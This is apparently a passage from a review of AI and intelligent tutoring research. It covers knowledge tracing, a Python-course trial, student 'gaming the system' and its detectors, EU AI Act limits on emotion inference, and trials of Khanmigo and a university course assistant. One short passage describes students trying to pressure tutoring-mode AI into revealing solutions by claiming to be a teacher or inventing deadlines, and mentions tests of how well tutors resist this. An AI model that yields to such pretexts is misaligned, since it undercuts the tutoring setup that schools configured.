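One solution is to have a language model read the conversation and a knowledge-tracing model track what the student knows. In 2025, Scarlatos and colleagues used a language model to identify the knowledge components in each exchange of tutoring dialogues and check whether the student's reply was correct. A knowledge-tracing model then used those labels as if they had come from a set of exercises. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, such combinations estimated students' knowledge in dialogues better than knowledge tracing alone.

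This division of work suits both methods. A language model can recognize a correct idea in unusual words, and the formula keeps one good reply from erasing a long series of errors. Vanacore and colleagues list knowledge tracing among the parts of older systems that conversational tutors should keep. But any mistake in the labels affects the estimate, and most knowledge-tracing models accept only right and wrong answers. *StudentSim* (2026), which reviews these models, points out that they can't use an explanation, a hint or a worked example to update the estimate.

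A question can reveal a lot about what a student knows. In a recent Python course, one student asked the AI tutor for the answer, while another asked how "remove" differs from "pop", two commands that delete items from a list. Neither message is right or wrong, but the second shows the student is thinking about the material. The researchers who ran the course built a tutor that could use this kind of evidence.

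### Choosing the next problem in a Python course

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues describe a five-month course they ran in 2025 with 1,047 students at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same lessons and the same GPT-4o chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers. The researchers randomly assigned students to two groups. One group worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other group, a program chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

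Ordinary knowledge tracing didn't suit the course. Students' first attempts at a program rarely worked, often because of a typing error, so scoring first attempts would have made it look as if nobody was learning. Scoring final answers would have hidden any failure to learn, because students had to solve each problem before moving on.

Chung and colleagues instead counted the serious attempts each student needed, using a language model to exclude versions of the code that changed only spacing or fixed a typo. In the course data, this count explained 14 percent of the variation in students' results, compared with 8 percent for a count of all attempts.

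The program assumed that the effort a student needed would fall with practice according to this formula:

new effort = c + (effort − c) × e^(−τ(1.2 + d))

Effort is the expected number of serious attempts a student needs on a standard problem, c is the lowest that number can fall for that student, and τ is the student's learning speed. The difficulty d runs from 0 for an easy problem to 3 for a very hard one. Suppose a student needs 6 attempts, could eventually need only 2, and has a learning speed of 0.2. The expected effort falls to 5.1 after an easy problem and to 3.7 after a very hard one. The researchers built in the assumption that harder problems teach more.

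Since c and τ were unknown for a new student, the program started with a range of possible values from earlier students, then gave more weight to the values that best predicted how many attempts the new student made. It also factored in how the student had used the chatbot earlier in the course. It was designed to raise the difficulty as the student closed the gap between the starting effort and c. The student in the example would do three easy problems before a medium one. A student who learned twice as fast would be ready for a hard problem after two easy ones.

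At the end of the course, students took a written exam without devices. In the main analysis of 770 students, those with personalized problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The gain was 0.22 among beginners and close to zero among students who already knew some Python, though the difference between the two gains was not quite statistically significant.

The main analysis left out 154 final-year students, who had taken a faster version of the course in which the program started working only about halfway through. Including these students lowered the overall gain to about 0.12, which was no longer statistically significant. The researchers had a good reason to leave them out but hadn't planned to do so in advance, so the main result is less certain than it appears.

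The students with personalized problems also practiced for longer. According to The Hechinger Report, they spent about an hour on each part of the course, while the others spent half an hour or less. Both groups completed about the same number of problems. The researchers' analysis suggests that the extra time and attempts account for nearly all of the gain. The personalized problems were also harder on average, so the trial can't separate the benefit of well-chosen problems from the benefit of harder ones. The researchers used their pilot study to argue that difficulty alone wasn't responsible, but that analysis included only 28 students.

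Chung and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to six to nine months of schooling, based on how much students typically learn in a year. Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report that this was "not a perfect estimate". The students had volunteered for a course that could help them get into college, and less motivated students might not work longer when given harder problems.

The trial is good evidence that choosing problems for students can improve learning even when they already have a capable chatbot, but weaker evidence that a language model has to supply the signals. In the researchers' simulations, their program scored 0.942 out of 1 for matching difficulty to the student. Without the language model's contributions to its starting estimate, it still scored 0.935. A rule based on ordinary knowledge tracing scored 0.673, but the simulated students learned exactly as the researchers'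 formula assumed, which gave their program an advantage.

The course also had resources that a general assistant usually lacks: a bank of 40 problems for each topic, software that checked every program, student accounts tied to school records, and a platform that blocked copying and pasting. A general assistant could still use the basic idea by offering another problem after helping with one, and choosing its difficulty based on how much help the student had just needed.

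### The cost of keeping a record

To track a learner for months, a system using classic knowledge tracing has to store only one probability for each skill. The Python platform kept a timestamped record of every code edit, submission and chat message. The researchers saw only data without names, partly to comply with Taiwan's privacy law, but the platform had to know who each student was.

Such records attract thieves. In December 2024, a hacker broke into PowerSchool, a company that stores records for schools, and stole information about millions of students. A general assistant's record could be more sensitive than a school's, because the learner may also have asked the assistant about an illness, a job or a family argument.

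People may also use the estimates for purposes the learner never agreed to. Watanabe and Ishimaru wanted to help new employees find out whom to ask for advice, and they call for versions that protect privacy. But an employer could use the same method to decide whom to promote or dismiss, even though the best model was off by 21 points on average. A school could use a tutor's estimates to place students in classes.

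An estimate that is kept for a long time can also harm the learner if it is wrong. If a student copies homework, the assistant may skip an explanation the student needs. If a student does badly on a few evenings, the assistant may assign problems that are too easy for months. A student who mastered fractions two years ago may also have forgotten them, and the standard formula doesn't account for forgetting.

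An assistant can avoid much of this by discarding its estimate at the end of each conversation. If a learner wants it to remember more, it could store a short list of topics that the learner can read, correct and delete. Without a stored record, the assistant has to check what a returning learner knows, but this need not take long. In the example at the start of this section, two correct steps without help raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.92.

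## Gaming the system: getting answers without learning

A tutor can estimate what a student knows only if the student is trying to solve the problems. Some students click through the hints until the last one gives the answer, or type 1, 2, 3, 4 into a box until the tutor accepts a number. Researchers call this gaming the system, which means getting correct answers by exploiting the tutor's feedback and hints without learning the material.

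Ryan Baker's *Gaming the System*, an essay looking back on eight years of research, dates the first report of the behavior to 1973, when students used teaching programs through teletype machines. Some researchers later called it "sleazing", a high-school student's word. Baker wanted a less insulting term and held a contest, which produced "gaming the system".

Gaming differs from cheating because it breaks no rule. Companies that prepare students for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, teach them to guess better by using the structure of the questions. Most people accept this but don't accept copying from a neighbor. Similarly, a student who presses a tutor's hint button five times in a row is using a feature the designers provided.

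Gaming also differs from off-task behavior such as chatting about the weekend, because a student who games is still moving through the problems. Baker at first classed gaming as a kind of off-task behavior, but dropped the idea after one paper.

### What observers saw in 2004

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, reports on 70 students aged about 12 to 14 at two American schools. The students spent two class periods on a Cognitive Tutor lesson about scatterplots, which are graphs of paired values. Two observers watched them one at a time, in a fixed order, for 20 seconds each, while pretending to look at someone else. The observers made 563 observations, about eight per student. The average test score rose from 40 percent before the lesson to 71 percent after it.

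Students worked on the lesson, or talked about it, 82 percent of the time. The table shows what they did in the rest.

| Behavior | Share of time | Students seen doing it | Correlation with final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about something else | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Doing nothing | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Other activity alone, such as reading a magazine | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

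Only the correlation for gaming was statistically reliable. It was about as strong as the correlation between final test scores and what students knew at the start (0.32), and it weakened only to −0.34 after adjusting for starting knowledge and general achievement.

Lost time can't explain this result, because students spent almost four times as long chatting as gaming. Baker and colleagues suggest that students may game on the steps they find hardest. Gaming lets them skip those steps, which they would still have to do after chatting.

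The eight students who gamed most averaged 44 percent on the final test, compared with 78 percent for the 53 students whom nobody saw gaming. But the frequent gamers had started far behind, scoring 8 percent on the first test against the non-gamers' 49 percent. For a fairer comparison, the researchers looked at the 24 non-gamers who had started with 17 percent or less, the highest starting score of any frequent gamer. These students averaged 68 percent on the final test. The 24-point gap is large, but with only eight frequent gamers it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

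Even a reliable gap wouldn't prove that gaming reduces learning, because the students chose whether to game. Those who did may have given up on mathematics and would have learned little anyway. They may also have started gaming because the lesson wasn't helping them. Matching students on their first test scores doesn't rule out these explanations, since a student who scores near zero could be almost ready for the topic or could lack the arithmetic it requires.

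Each student was also observed for less than three minutes in total, in eight intervals of 20 seconds, so a single observation could determine whether they counted as a frequent or an occasional gamer.

### Finding gaming in the logs

To respond to gaming, a tutor must recognize it without a human observer. Researchers therefore built detectors, programs that look for gaming in the tutor's record of each student's actions.

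*Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, describes a gaming detector that used 26 facts about each action, such as how long it took and how often the student had made errors on that skill before. The detector classified each action as gaming or not, then added up the results to estimate how much of the time each student gamed. The researchers adjusted it until these estimates fitted what classroom observers had seen.

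They scored the detector by AUC, the measure used earlier for knowledge-tracing models. Here, AUC is the chance that the detector correctly distinguishes a student who gamed and learned little from one who didn't game, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 students, scatterplot lesson | Same class year and lesson | 0.85 |
| 2003 students, scatterplot lesson | 2004 students, same lesson | 0.76 |
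| 2004 students, scatterplot lesson | 2003 students, same lesson | 0.77 |
| 2004 students, scatterplot lesson | Same students, geometry lesson | 0.55 |
| 2004 students, geometry lesson | Same students, scatterplot lesson | 0.53 |

The detector worked fairly well on new students but hardly better than guessing on a new lesson. Observers saw no real difference in how students gamed the two lessons. In the logs, however, gaming the scatterplot lesson showed up as errors on pop-up menus and bursts of quick actions, and gaming the geometry lesson as repeated help requests on skills the student usually got wrong. A detector trained on both lessons worked on both but failed on the previous year's students, with a score of 0.54. Later versions did transfer between lessons of the same tutor.

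In *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models*, Paquette, Baker and colleagues (2015) studied how an expert decided which short log excerpts, called clips, showed gaming. They turned the expert's reasoning into 13 patterns. In one, a student enters a wrong answer and within a few seconds tries the same answer in a different box.

The researchers measured agreement between the patterns and human coders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.33 in the algebra tutor the patterns came from, 0.46 to 0.48 in the scatterplot lesson, and only 0.23 to 0.26 in ASSISTments, the homework platform, where problems have a different structure. The patterns had captured something general about gaming, but they were unreliable for judging any single clip.

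Detectors can also go out of date. In *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*, Levin, Baker and colleagues trained four kinds of detector on Cognitive Tutor logs from 2005 and tested them on 2021 logs from the same software, by then called MATHia. A decision tree, a simple sequence of yes-or-no questions, scored almost as well on the new data (0.72) as on the old (0.74). A random forest, which combines many such trees, did better on the old data (0.78) but no better than guessing on the new (0.51). The most modern method fell from 0.76 to 0.33, which means it usually picked the wrong clip.

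Levin and colleagues couldn't tell which changes caused this. The students, the screens and the hints had all changed, and the tutor probably recognized more errors as common mistakes. Companies revise general assistants far more often than once every 16 years, so they would have to keep checking any detector against new human judgments.

### Gaming that does no harm

Some students game the system and still learn. When the researchers sorted gaming students by how much they had learned, they found two groups that observers could not tell apart, but whose logged behavior differed. The 2003 detector distinguished the two groups almost perfectly in the class year it was trained on, with a score of 0.96, but its score dropped to 0.69 on the next year's students. That next year's students gamed 88 percent more often, but a smaller share of the gamers learned poorly.

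Harmful gaming tends to occur on the steps a student finds hardest. A student who games a step they could already do loses little. Shih and colleagues have argued that some students who click straight through to the bottom-out hint, which gives the answer, may be using it as a worked example.

In *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, Baker, Roll and colleagues used a gaming detector to study 102 more students. After they adjusted for first-test scores, harmful gaming was again associated with lower final scores, and harmless gaming was not. This supports the 2004 finding less than it seems to, because the researchers had used students' learning to define harmful gaming when they trained the detector, so the link with low scores was partly built in.

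A tutor that penalizes every rapid series of hint requests will also penalize students who are learning from the answers.

### Why students game

Researchers and teachers both expected that students who gamed the system did so because of performance goals, meaning they cared more about looking successful than about learning. A student who wants to finish more problems than anyone else has an obvious reason to take shortcuts.

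In the study of 102 students, those with performance goals did not game more than others. They worked more slowly, made slightly fewer errors and learned just as much. Gaming produces many mistakes, which these students may have wanted to avoid from minute to minute.

*Why Students Engage in "Gaming the System" Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) combined that study with two others and tested 13 explanations in all. Students answered questionnaires, and detectors estimated how much each student gamed. The table gives some of the results. A positive number means students who agreed with the statement gamed more.

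| Statement | Correlation with gaming |
|---|---|
| I am good at math | −0.26 |
| I try to finish what I begin | −0.26 |
| Many problems were frustrating because they were too hard | 0.23 |
| I like math class | −0.21 |
| Being told the answer helped more than reading the hints | 0.12 |
| I worry about doing poorly on a new problem | −0.04 |

All but the last of these were statistically reliable, though none was strong. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for less than 7 percent of the variation in how much students gamed. The frustration question came at the end of the school year, so it can't show whether frustration led to gaming or whether students who skipped the material became frustrated because they then found the problems too hard.

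Of the 18 teachers surveyed, 12 listed frustration among their top three reasons for gaming the system and 11 listed a lack of self-drive, and the data broadly supported both. But 9 chose performance goals and only 4 chose dislike of mathematics, even though dislike of mathematics turned out to matter more.

The fifth row of the table gives some evidence that some students game the system because they want a worked example. Students who thought the answer was more useful than the hints gamed slightly more. Some of them may have been right, since a beginner who can't make sense of "parallel lines have the same slope" may learn more from seeing the finished step. Others may just have wanted to finish, and the questionnaire can't separate the two groups.

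Whether students game the system may depend more on the lesson than on their character. Baker, Corbett and colleagues report in *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces* that, in a middle-school tutor, differences between lessons explained 55 percent of the variation in gaming, while differences between students explained only 16 percent. In an algebra tutor, each explained 18 percent, even though there were far fewer lessons than students.

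The researchers then described about 20 algebra lessons by 79 features. Students gamed more when a lesson had toolbar icons they couldn't interpret, used the same number for two different quantities, gave hints full of abstract principles, or had hints that didn't improve later performance when students read them. They gamed less when the problems contained text that wasn't strictly mathematical, which authors usually add to make a problem more interesting.

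With 79 features and only about 20 lessons, some of these links are probably accidental. Lessons whose hints mentioned a missing part of the screen had less gaming, for example, but such hints make no sense as a cause. The general pattern still fits the questionnaires. A confusing lesson frustrates students, and if the hints don't help, taking the answer is a sensible way to get past the step.

### What happened when tutors responded

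A response can reduce gaming without improving learning, so the table lists the two results in separate columns. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, by Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, provides most of the table through its review and the last row through its own trial.

| Response | Effect on gaming | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to ask only when necessary, with a ten-second wait for hints | Fewer hint requests | No overall change; a possible gain for students who knew little |
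| Graphs of each student's behavior | Less gaming | No test of learning |
| Scooter, an animated dog, with extra exercises | Less gaming | A gain for students who got many exercises |
| A mathematics lesson turned into a game | Less gaming | Higher test scores |
| No hints or feedback until the end of a problem set | Removes the chance to game during the set | A possible gain for students likely to game |

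Designers first tried to make gaming difficult. They split hints into several levels, partly because students had overused a button that showed the answer at once. In 2005, Murray and VanLehn tested a stronger barrier, a ten-second wait. Some students found new ways to game, and Baker and colleagues warn that such barriers make help less useful to everyone else. Even a mastery threshold doesn't stop a patient student, because the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones.

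MATHia now makes students wait a few seconds between hints. In the data that Levin and colleagues used, coders found gaming in 5.5 percent of the clips from 2005 and 5.2 percent of those from 2021. The two samples had different students and different coders, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the wait, but the wait hasn't ended gaming.

Telling students to behave better has a similar record. Messages from the Help Tutor improved students' use of hints but not their geometry. Graphs that let students and their teacher see who was gaming may have worked partly because students felt watched. Baker notes that when a teacher tells a student to stop gaming, the student typically starts again as soon as the teacher walks away.

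Scooter, an animated dog that Baker and colleagues tested in 2006, was designed to help students make up the learning they lost by gaming. The dog looked pleased when a student made an effort and upset when the student gamed. It also gave extra exercises on the material the student had skipped. Students who received many of these exercises showed the learning benefit. But the tutor assigned the exercises based on what each student did, not at random, so those students may have differed from other gamers in ways that affected how much they learned. And because the dog's expressions and the exercises were tested together, the experiment can't show whether the expressions contributed anything.

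Changing the lesson to discourage gaming avoids the need to detect which students are doing it. In a 2021 study by Richey and colleagues, students used either ordinary mathematics software or a game version in which characters gave them a reason to solve the problems. Students gamed the system less in the game version, and the analysis attributed all of that version's advantage on the tests to this reduction. *Closing the Loop* describes Baker's design for a direct test of the link between confusing lessons and gaming. The experiment would compare a heavily gamed algebra lesson with two revised versions. Both had fewer abstract hints and a giant arrow showing where to work next, and one also had more interesting problem texts.

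Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues asked whether students who game the system would do better with a different program. They used a trial that had randomly assigned seventh graders in ten American schools to one of four programs for nine half-hour sessions. Two were algebra games, and two were versions of ASSISTments with the same 218 problems. One version gave hints and feedback immediately, and the other gave them only after the student had finished the problem set.

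Only students with immediate hints and feedback could game the system in the usual way. The researchers therefore used that group to learn how earlier test scores and other background facts predicted gaming, then estimated how likely each student in the other groups would have been to game. Likely gamers seemed to learn more when hints and feedback were delayed, while students unlikely to game did better with immediate help. One of the two games helped students regardless of how likely they were to game the system, but the other harmed the likely gamers.

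This is better evidence than a comparison of students who chose to game with those who didn't, because students were randomly assigned to programs. But the researchers had to guess who the gamers were in three of the four groups, and many students dropped out during the COVID-19 pandemic. The result justifies testing delayed help with students who game the system, but not imposing it on a whole class.

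### When asking for the answer is allowed

A student doesn't need to game a general assistant to get an answer, because the assistant is built to respond to requests and "solve this equation" is a normal one. A student who sends that request may be skipping the work, checking a finished solution or looking for an example to study.

Chat also removes the old signs of gaming. A Cognitive Tutor's log might show four hint requests in six seconds, followed by a correct answer. In a chat, one message can produce the whole solution, so there is no suspicious series of clicks. A detector would have to work out the student's purpose from that message.

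Reported rates of answer-seeking differ widely between recent studies. In the 2026 trials described earlier, 61 percent of the adults given Liu and colleagues' fraction assistant used it mainly for answers, but only 9 percent of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's essay trial had it simply do the work. The trials involved different people and different tasks, and either difference could explain the gap.

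Students can receive a complete solution without asking for one. The assistant in Lee and colleagues' programming course gave complete solutions in more than half of its replies, and some of those students may have wanted only an explanation. The number of solutions students receive is therefore a poor measure of how many students are trying to avoid work.

Pasting a whole assignment into the chat is easier to observe, but stopping it has not been shown to help. The written advice in Franco and colleagues' study reduced pasting without raising exam scores. The Python course in Taipei blocked pasting for every student, so it can't show whether the block helped.

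Gaming in the original sense returns when a school or company sets the assistant to a tutoring mode, because the student can then look for ways around the tutor's rules. A student might type a nonsense attempt because the tutor requires one, claim to be a teacher, or insist that the deadline is in ten minutes. Pisan's tests used scripted students to measure how well a tutor resisted pressure to reveal solutions, so they can't show how often real students apply that pressure, or whether those who give up go back to the problem or open another assistant.

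That last possibility limits what any tutor can achieve by blocking. A student in a 2004 classroom had only one tutor on the screen and a teacher in the room, but a student at home has neither restriction.

### Accusing the wrong student

Because gaming is uncommon, even a good detector will often be wrong when it flags someone. Suppose 5 percent of clips contain gaming, and a detector catches 80 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the rest. In 1,000 clips, it will correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95, so about 70 percent of its flags will be wrong.

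People also disagree about what counts as gaming. Paquette and colleagues used labels from two trained coders who had read the same 600 clips. One marked 29 clips as gaming and the other marked 33, but only 19 clips were in both sets. If a student disputes a detector's label, an expert may therefore agree with the student.

The rules can flag honest work as gaming. One of the 13 patterns is two wrong attempts followed by a third in the same box, with each answer differing from the last by only a character or two. A student who enters 15, then 1.5, then 0.15 would fit this pattern. That student may be guessing, or may understand the method and be unsure where the decimal point goes.

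When a tutor wrongly flags a student for gaming, the harm depends on what the tutor does next. An extra exercise takes a minute and lets the student show they can already do it. A message saying "you are not trying" insults a student who is. A report to the teacher could affect a grade, and the student may never learn why. In 2004, Baker and colleagues suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading. They noted that students would then have a reason to appear to be trying, even when they weren't.

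A general assistant has less evidence than these detectors had and serves a wider range of users, so it has even less basis for accusing a student of gaming the system. It can respond to an apparent shortcut without judging the student's motives. If someone who is studying for a test asks for three answers in a row, the assistant could offer a similar problem to try alone, which is useful if the student was gaming the system and does no harm otherwise.

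### Reading emotions and European law

If frustration leads to gaming, a tutor could try to detect the frustration first. Researchers call this affect detection. In 2010, Baker's *Building Generalizable Fine-grained Detectors* set out a plan to detect boredom, frustration and engaged concentration, as well as gaming, in tutors for algebra, geometry, chemistry and other subjects.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which describes physical or behavioral characteristics such as a person's face or voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the prohibition is likewise limited to systems that use biometric data. A school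 therefore can't use a webcam to judge whether students look frustrated with algebra.

A gaming detector that reads only the tutor's log almost certainly falls outside this prohibition, because it identifies how a student uses the software rather than an emotion, and because answers, hint requests and the time between them are not normally biometric data. The prohibition probably doesn't cover a program that infers frustration from the same log either, since it still uses no biometric data. The guidelines also exclude systems that infer emotion from the content of written text, so an assistant that infers frustration from a student typing "I hate this" would fall outside the prohibition too.

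Timing data can fall under the prohibition, however, because the guidelines treat the way a person types as biometric. Recording that a student took four seconds to answer is different from analyzing the rhythm of their keystrokes, but a developer who adds keystroke analysis to improve a frustration detector would probably bring the detector under the prohibition.

A detector that the Act does not prohibit may still be classed as high-risk. This category includes AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes in schools, and the Act sets requirements for their accuracy, documentation and human oversight. A log-based gaming detector that only triggers an extra exercise might fall outside the category, depending on how much it steers a student's learning. If a school used the detector's output to decide grades, the detector would probably be high-risk.

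## Classroom conditions and voluntary use

In most of the school experiments described so far, someone made sure students used the tutor. The school set aside a class period for it, and a teacher stayed in the room and assigned problems on what the class was studying. A person using a general assistant at home usually has none of this, so it matters how much of the older systems' success came from the setting.

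Few researchers have changed the setting while keeping the software the same. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from programs that did well in one year or one group of schools but not in another.

### Cognitive Tutor Algebra in 147 schools

In 2014, John Pane and colleagues published a randomized trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. It covered more than 19,000 students at 147 middle and high schools in seven states, according to the *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* (2023) from Carnegie Learning, which sells the program. Schools in the program group adopted a whole algebra course that combined the software with a textbook, so the trial can't separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the rest of the course.

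The Institute of Education Sciences, a US government research agency, reports no reliable difference in test scores in the first year. In the second year, students at high schools using the program scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than students at the comparison schools, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically reliable, possibly because the samples were smaller.

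The most natural explanation for the better second year is that teachers needed a year to learn how to run the course. By then they would have known where students got stuck and how to fit the computer sessions around their lessons. But the trial can't confirm this, because teachers weren't randomly assigned different levels of experience. Chance may also have contributed, since a reliable result in one year but not the other doesn't prove that the two years differed.

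Even with practice, schools did not run the program exactly as its designers intended. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) examined the software's logs from the trial and found that students often moved on from a section without mastering it. The gains in high schools therefore did not depend on every student meeting the mastery threshold, though scores might have risen more if more students had.

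Eedi, the platform in the LearnLM trial, has also seen different results from the same software. According to Eedi, teachers in a successful trial used its data in their lessons, for example starting the next day's class with the homework question that most students had got wrong. In a second trial, only 33 percent of teachers used Eedi in the classroom, and the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Eedi attributes the difference to how teachers used the platform. The company gave this explanation after the fact, and the trials may have differed in other ways, but it is plausible. A teacher who sees that half the class made the same mistake can reteach the idea to everyone, including students who skipped the homework.

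### How much students use optional software

When schools merely make learning software available, most students use it very little. Education researchers call this the "five-percent problem". Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that, as a rule of thumb, only about 5 percent of students use a program as much as its makers recommend. The median American user of Khan Academy, a free site with lessons and exercises, practices for only a few hours a year.

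Low use also makes it hard to judge whether a program works. Developers often report the gains of students who used it as recommended, but those students are a small group who chose to practice.

Setting aside time for a program doesn't guarantee that students will use it. In a study of an AI reading tutor for elementary schools, students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one school district and about five in another, according to LA School Report. Some students also had a human tutor to encourage them, which increased use but did not improve their reading. Robinson, one of the researchers, says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that the results don't necessarily mean AI tutoring fails: "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

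Students seem to do more when teachers choose the work. During the 2025–26 school year, 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a math program with an AI tutor. Teachers picked the problems and could upload their own. Barshay reports that half the students solved at least two problems a week, and that they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who did less. The study was not randomized, so motivation could explain the higher scores.

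Even so, only 6 percent of the students used Goblins for half an hour a week, the amount commonly recommended for such programs. Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects students liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. The study can't show whether the cartoon or the assigned problems did more to get students working.

### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee schools

The largest trial of a language-model tutor in ordinary schools addressed low use by making practice part of the school day. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist.

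In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The software used each student's latest test scores to choose exercises at the right level. Khanmigo was set to coach students with questions and hints, without giving answers. Students in the other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software. The trial therefore compared two kinds of remedial session and can't isolate the effect of the chat.

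Students in the Khanmigo grades practiced for about 30 minutes a week. The timetable allowed more than two hours, but schools canceled or shortened sessions because of tests, assemblies and staff absences. In the second year, students still in the remedial program averaged 45 minutes.

The analysis included about 1,100 to 1,600 students each term. The mathematics gain was 0.02 standard deviations in the first year, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 in the second, which was statistically significant. The second year also looked better in Pane and colleagues' trial. Here, students' total practice had also nearly doubled, from 5.7 hours to 10.8, but the difference between the two years' gains could easily be due to chance.

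These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial program. Oreopoulos and Low also estimated the gain for a student who stayed all year. In the second year, students in the Khanmigo grades spent about 61 percent of their terms in the program, and dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives roughly 0.14. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasizes this larger figure in his post *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The figure is too high if students who left the program kept some of their gains, because the calculation attributes the whole gain to those who stayed.

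The researchers had access to the messages that 563 students sent in the second year. Of these students, 96 percent wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student used it on only a third of practice days and wrote to it in just 17 percent of exercise sessions that included a mistake. When students wrote, they rarely asked a question about mathematics or explained their reasoning.

| What students sent | Share of messages |
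|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a yes or no, or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers in the first row may show that students were making little effort, or only that they were doing as Khanmigo asked, since its repeated short questions would lead to short answers.

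On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made the Khanmigo chat more visible by having it open automatically soon after an exercise loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it.

Practice alone could account for the gains. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo estimated that each hour of practice in a year raised scores by 0.0047 standard deviations on average, and by 0.0086 in classrooms where students mastered skills most efficiently. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice would raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations, a range that includes the 0.08 gain in Tennessee. But the earlier study wasn't randomized and found smaller gains per hour for weaker students, so Khanmigo may still have contributed.

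Among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills per week improved more. After accounting for this, the researchers found no link between the number of chats and improvement. The students chose how much to chat, so this comparison can't prove that the chats were useless. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains came mainly from structured practice at the right level. The improvement was still cheap, at about $15 per student per year, because the schools were already paying for the sessions.

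The test may also overstate the program's effect, because Khan Academy used scores from the same series of tests to choose each student's exercises. The researchers plan to add results from Tennessee's state exam, which has no such connection to the software.

### An assistant for courses at the University of Maryland

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports on a fall 2025 trial of an AI tutor that students were free to ignore. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose half of the 30 to add the university's tutor to their course pages.

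The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and used readings, slides and other materials that the instructor selected. Instructors could set it to answer directly, which was the default, or to guide students toward an answer. Only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode on.

The table shows the estimated effects of having the assistant in a course, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Courses compared | Effect |
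|---|---|---|
| Final grade | Sections of the same course | −0.37 |
| Final grade | All courses | −0.29 |
| Participation in online course activities | Sections of the same course | −0.90 |
| Days active on the course site | Sections of the same course | −0.51 |
| Course pages viewed | Sections of the same course | −0.37 |

The estimate for grades across all courses is weaker evidence than the one for sections of the same course, because it was statistically significant only at p < 0.10, not the usual p < 0.05. The declines in online activity were similarly large across all courses. Students who were the first in their family to attend college lost more than twice as much in final grades as other students.

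Liu, Sweet and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other ways of learning. Online participation included quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, which are often part of the practice in a course. Students who used the assistant were also more likely than non-users to report asking the instructor fewer questions. Of their requests to the assistant, 73.8 percent were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7 percent were for feedback on their own work.

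But the education researcher Brendan Bartanen points out in a critique, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), that only about 15 percent of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had just one session. Most courses had almost no use. Bartanen argues that such large losses are not believable when so few students used the tool, and that one could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason alone.

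A calculation supports this objection. If the assistant harmed only the 15 percent who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the average by 0.37, enough to put a typical student below 99 percent of the class. Use may have been higher in the sections that produced the 0.37 estimate, but even at twice the rate, users' grades would have had to fall by more than 1.2 standard deviations.

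If the effect is real, the assistant's presence must also have affected students who never opened it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues say their results must be understood in light of wider AI use at the university and in society. For instance, a link to an official assistant might have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their assignments. The trial didn't test this explanation directly.

Differences between instructors are another possible cause. Even with random assignment, a few strict graders could noticeably lower the average of a group with only 15 instructors. An instructor who sets fewer online quizzes will record less participation, however hard the students work. Final grades are also a less direct measure of learning than the unaided tests in other trials, because they usually include homework and depend on each instructor's standards.

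Other evidence on displacement is less alarming. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* that students in their Berlin experiment learned more with an AI tutor without reading less carefully. But those students were preparing for a single exam with a reward for doing well, and the experiment couldn't show what happens over a semester.

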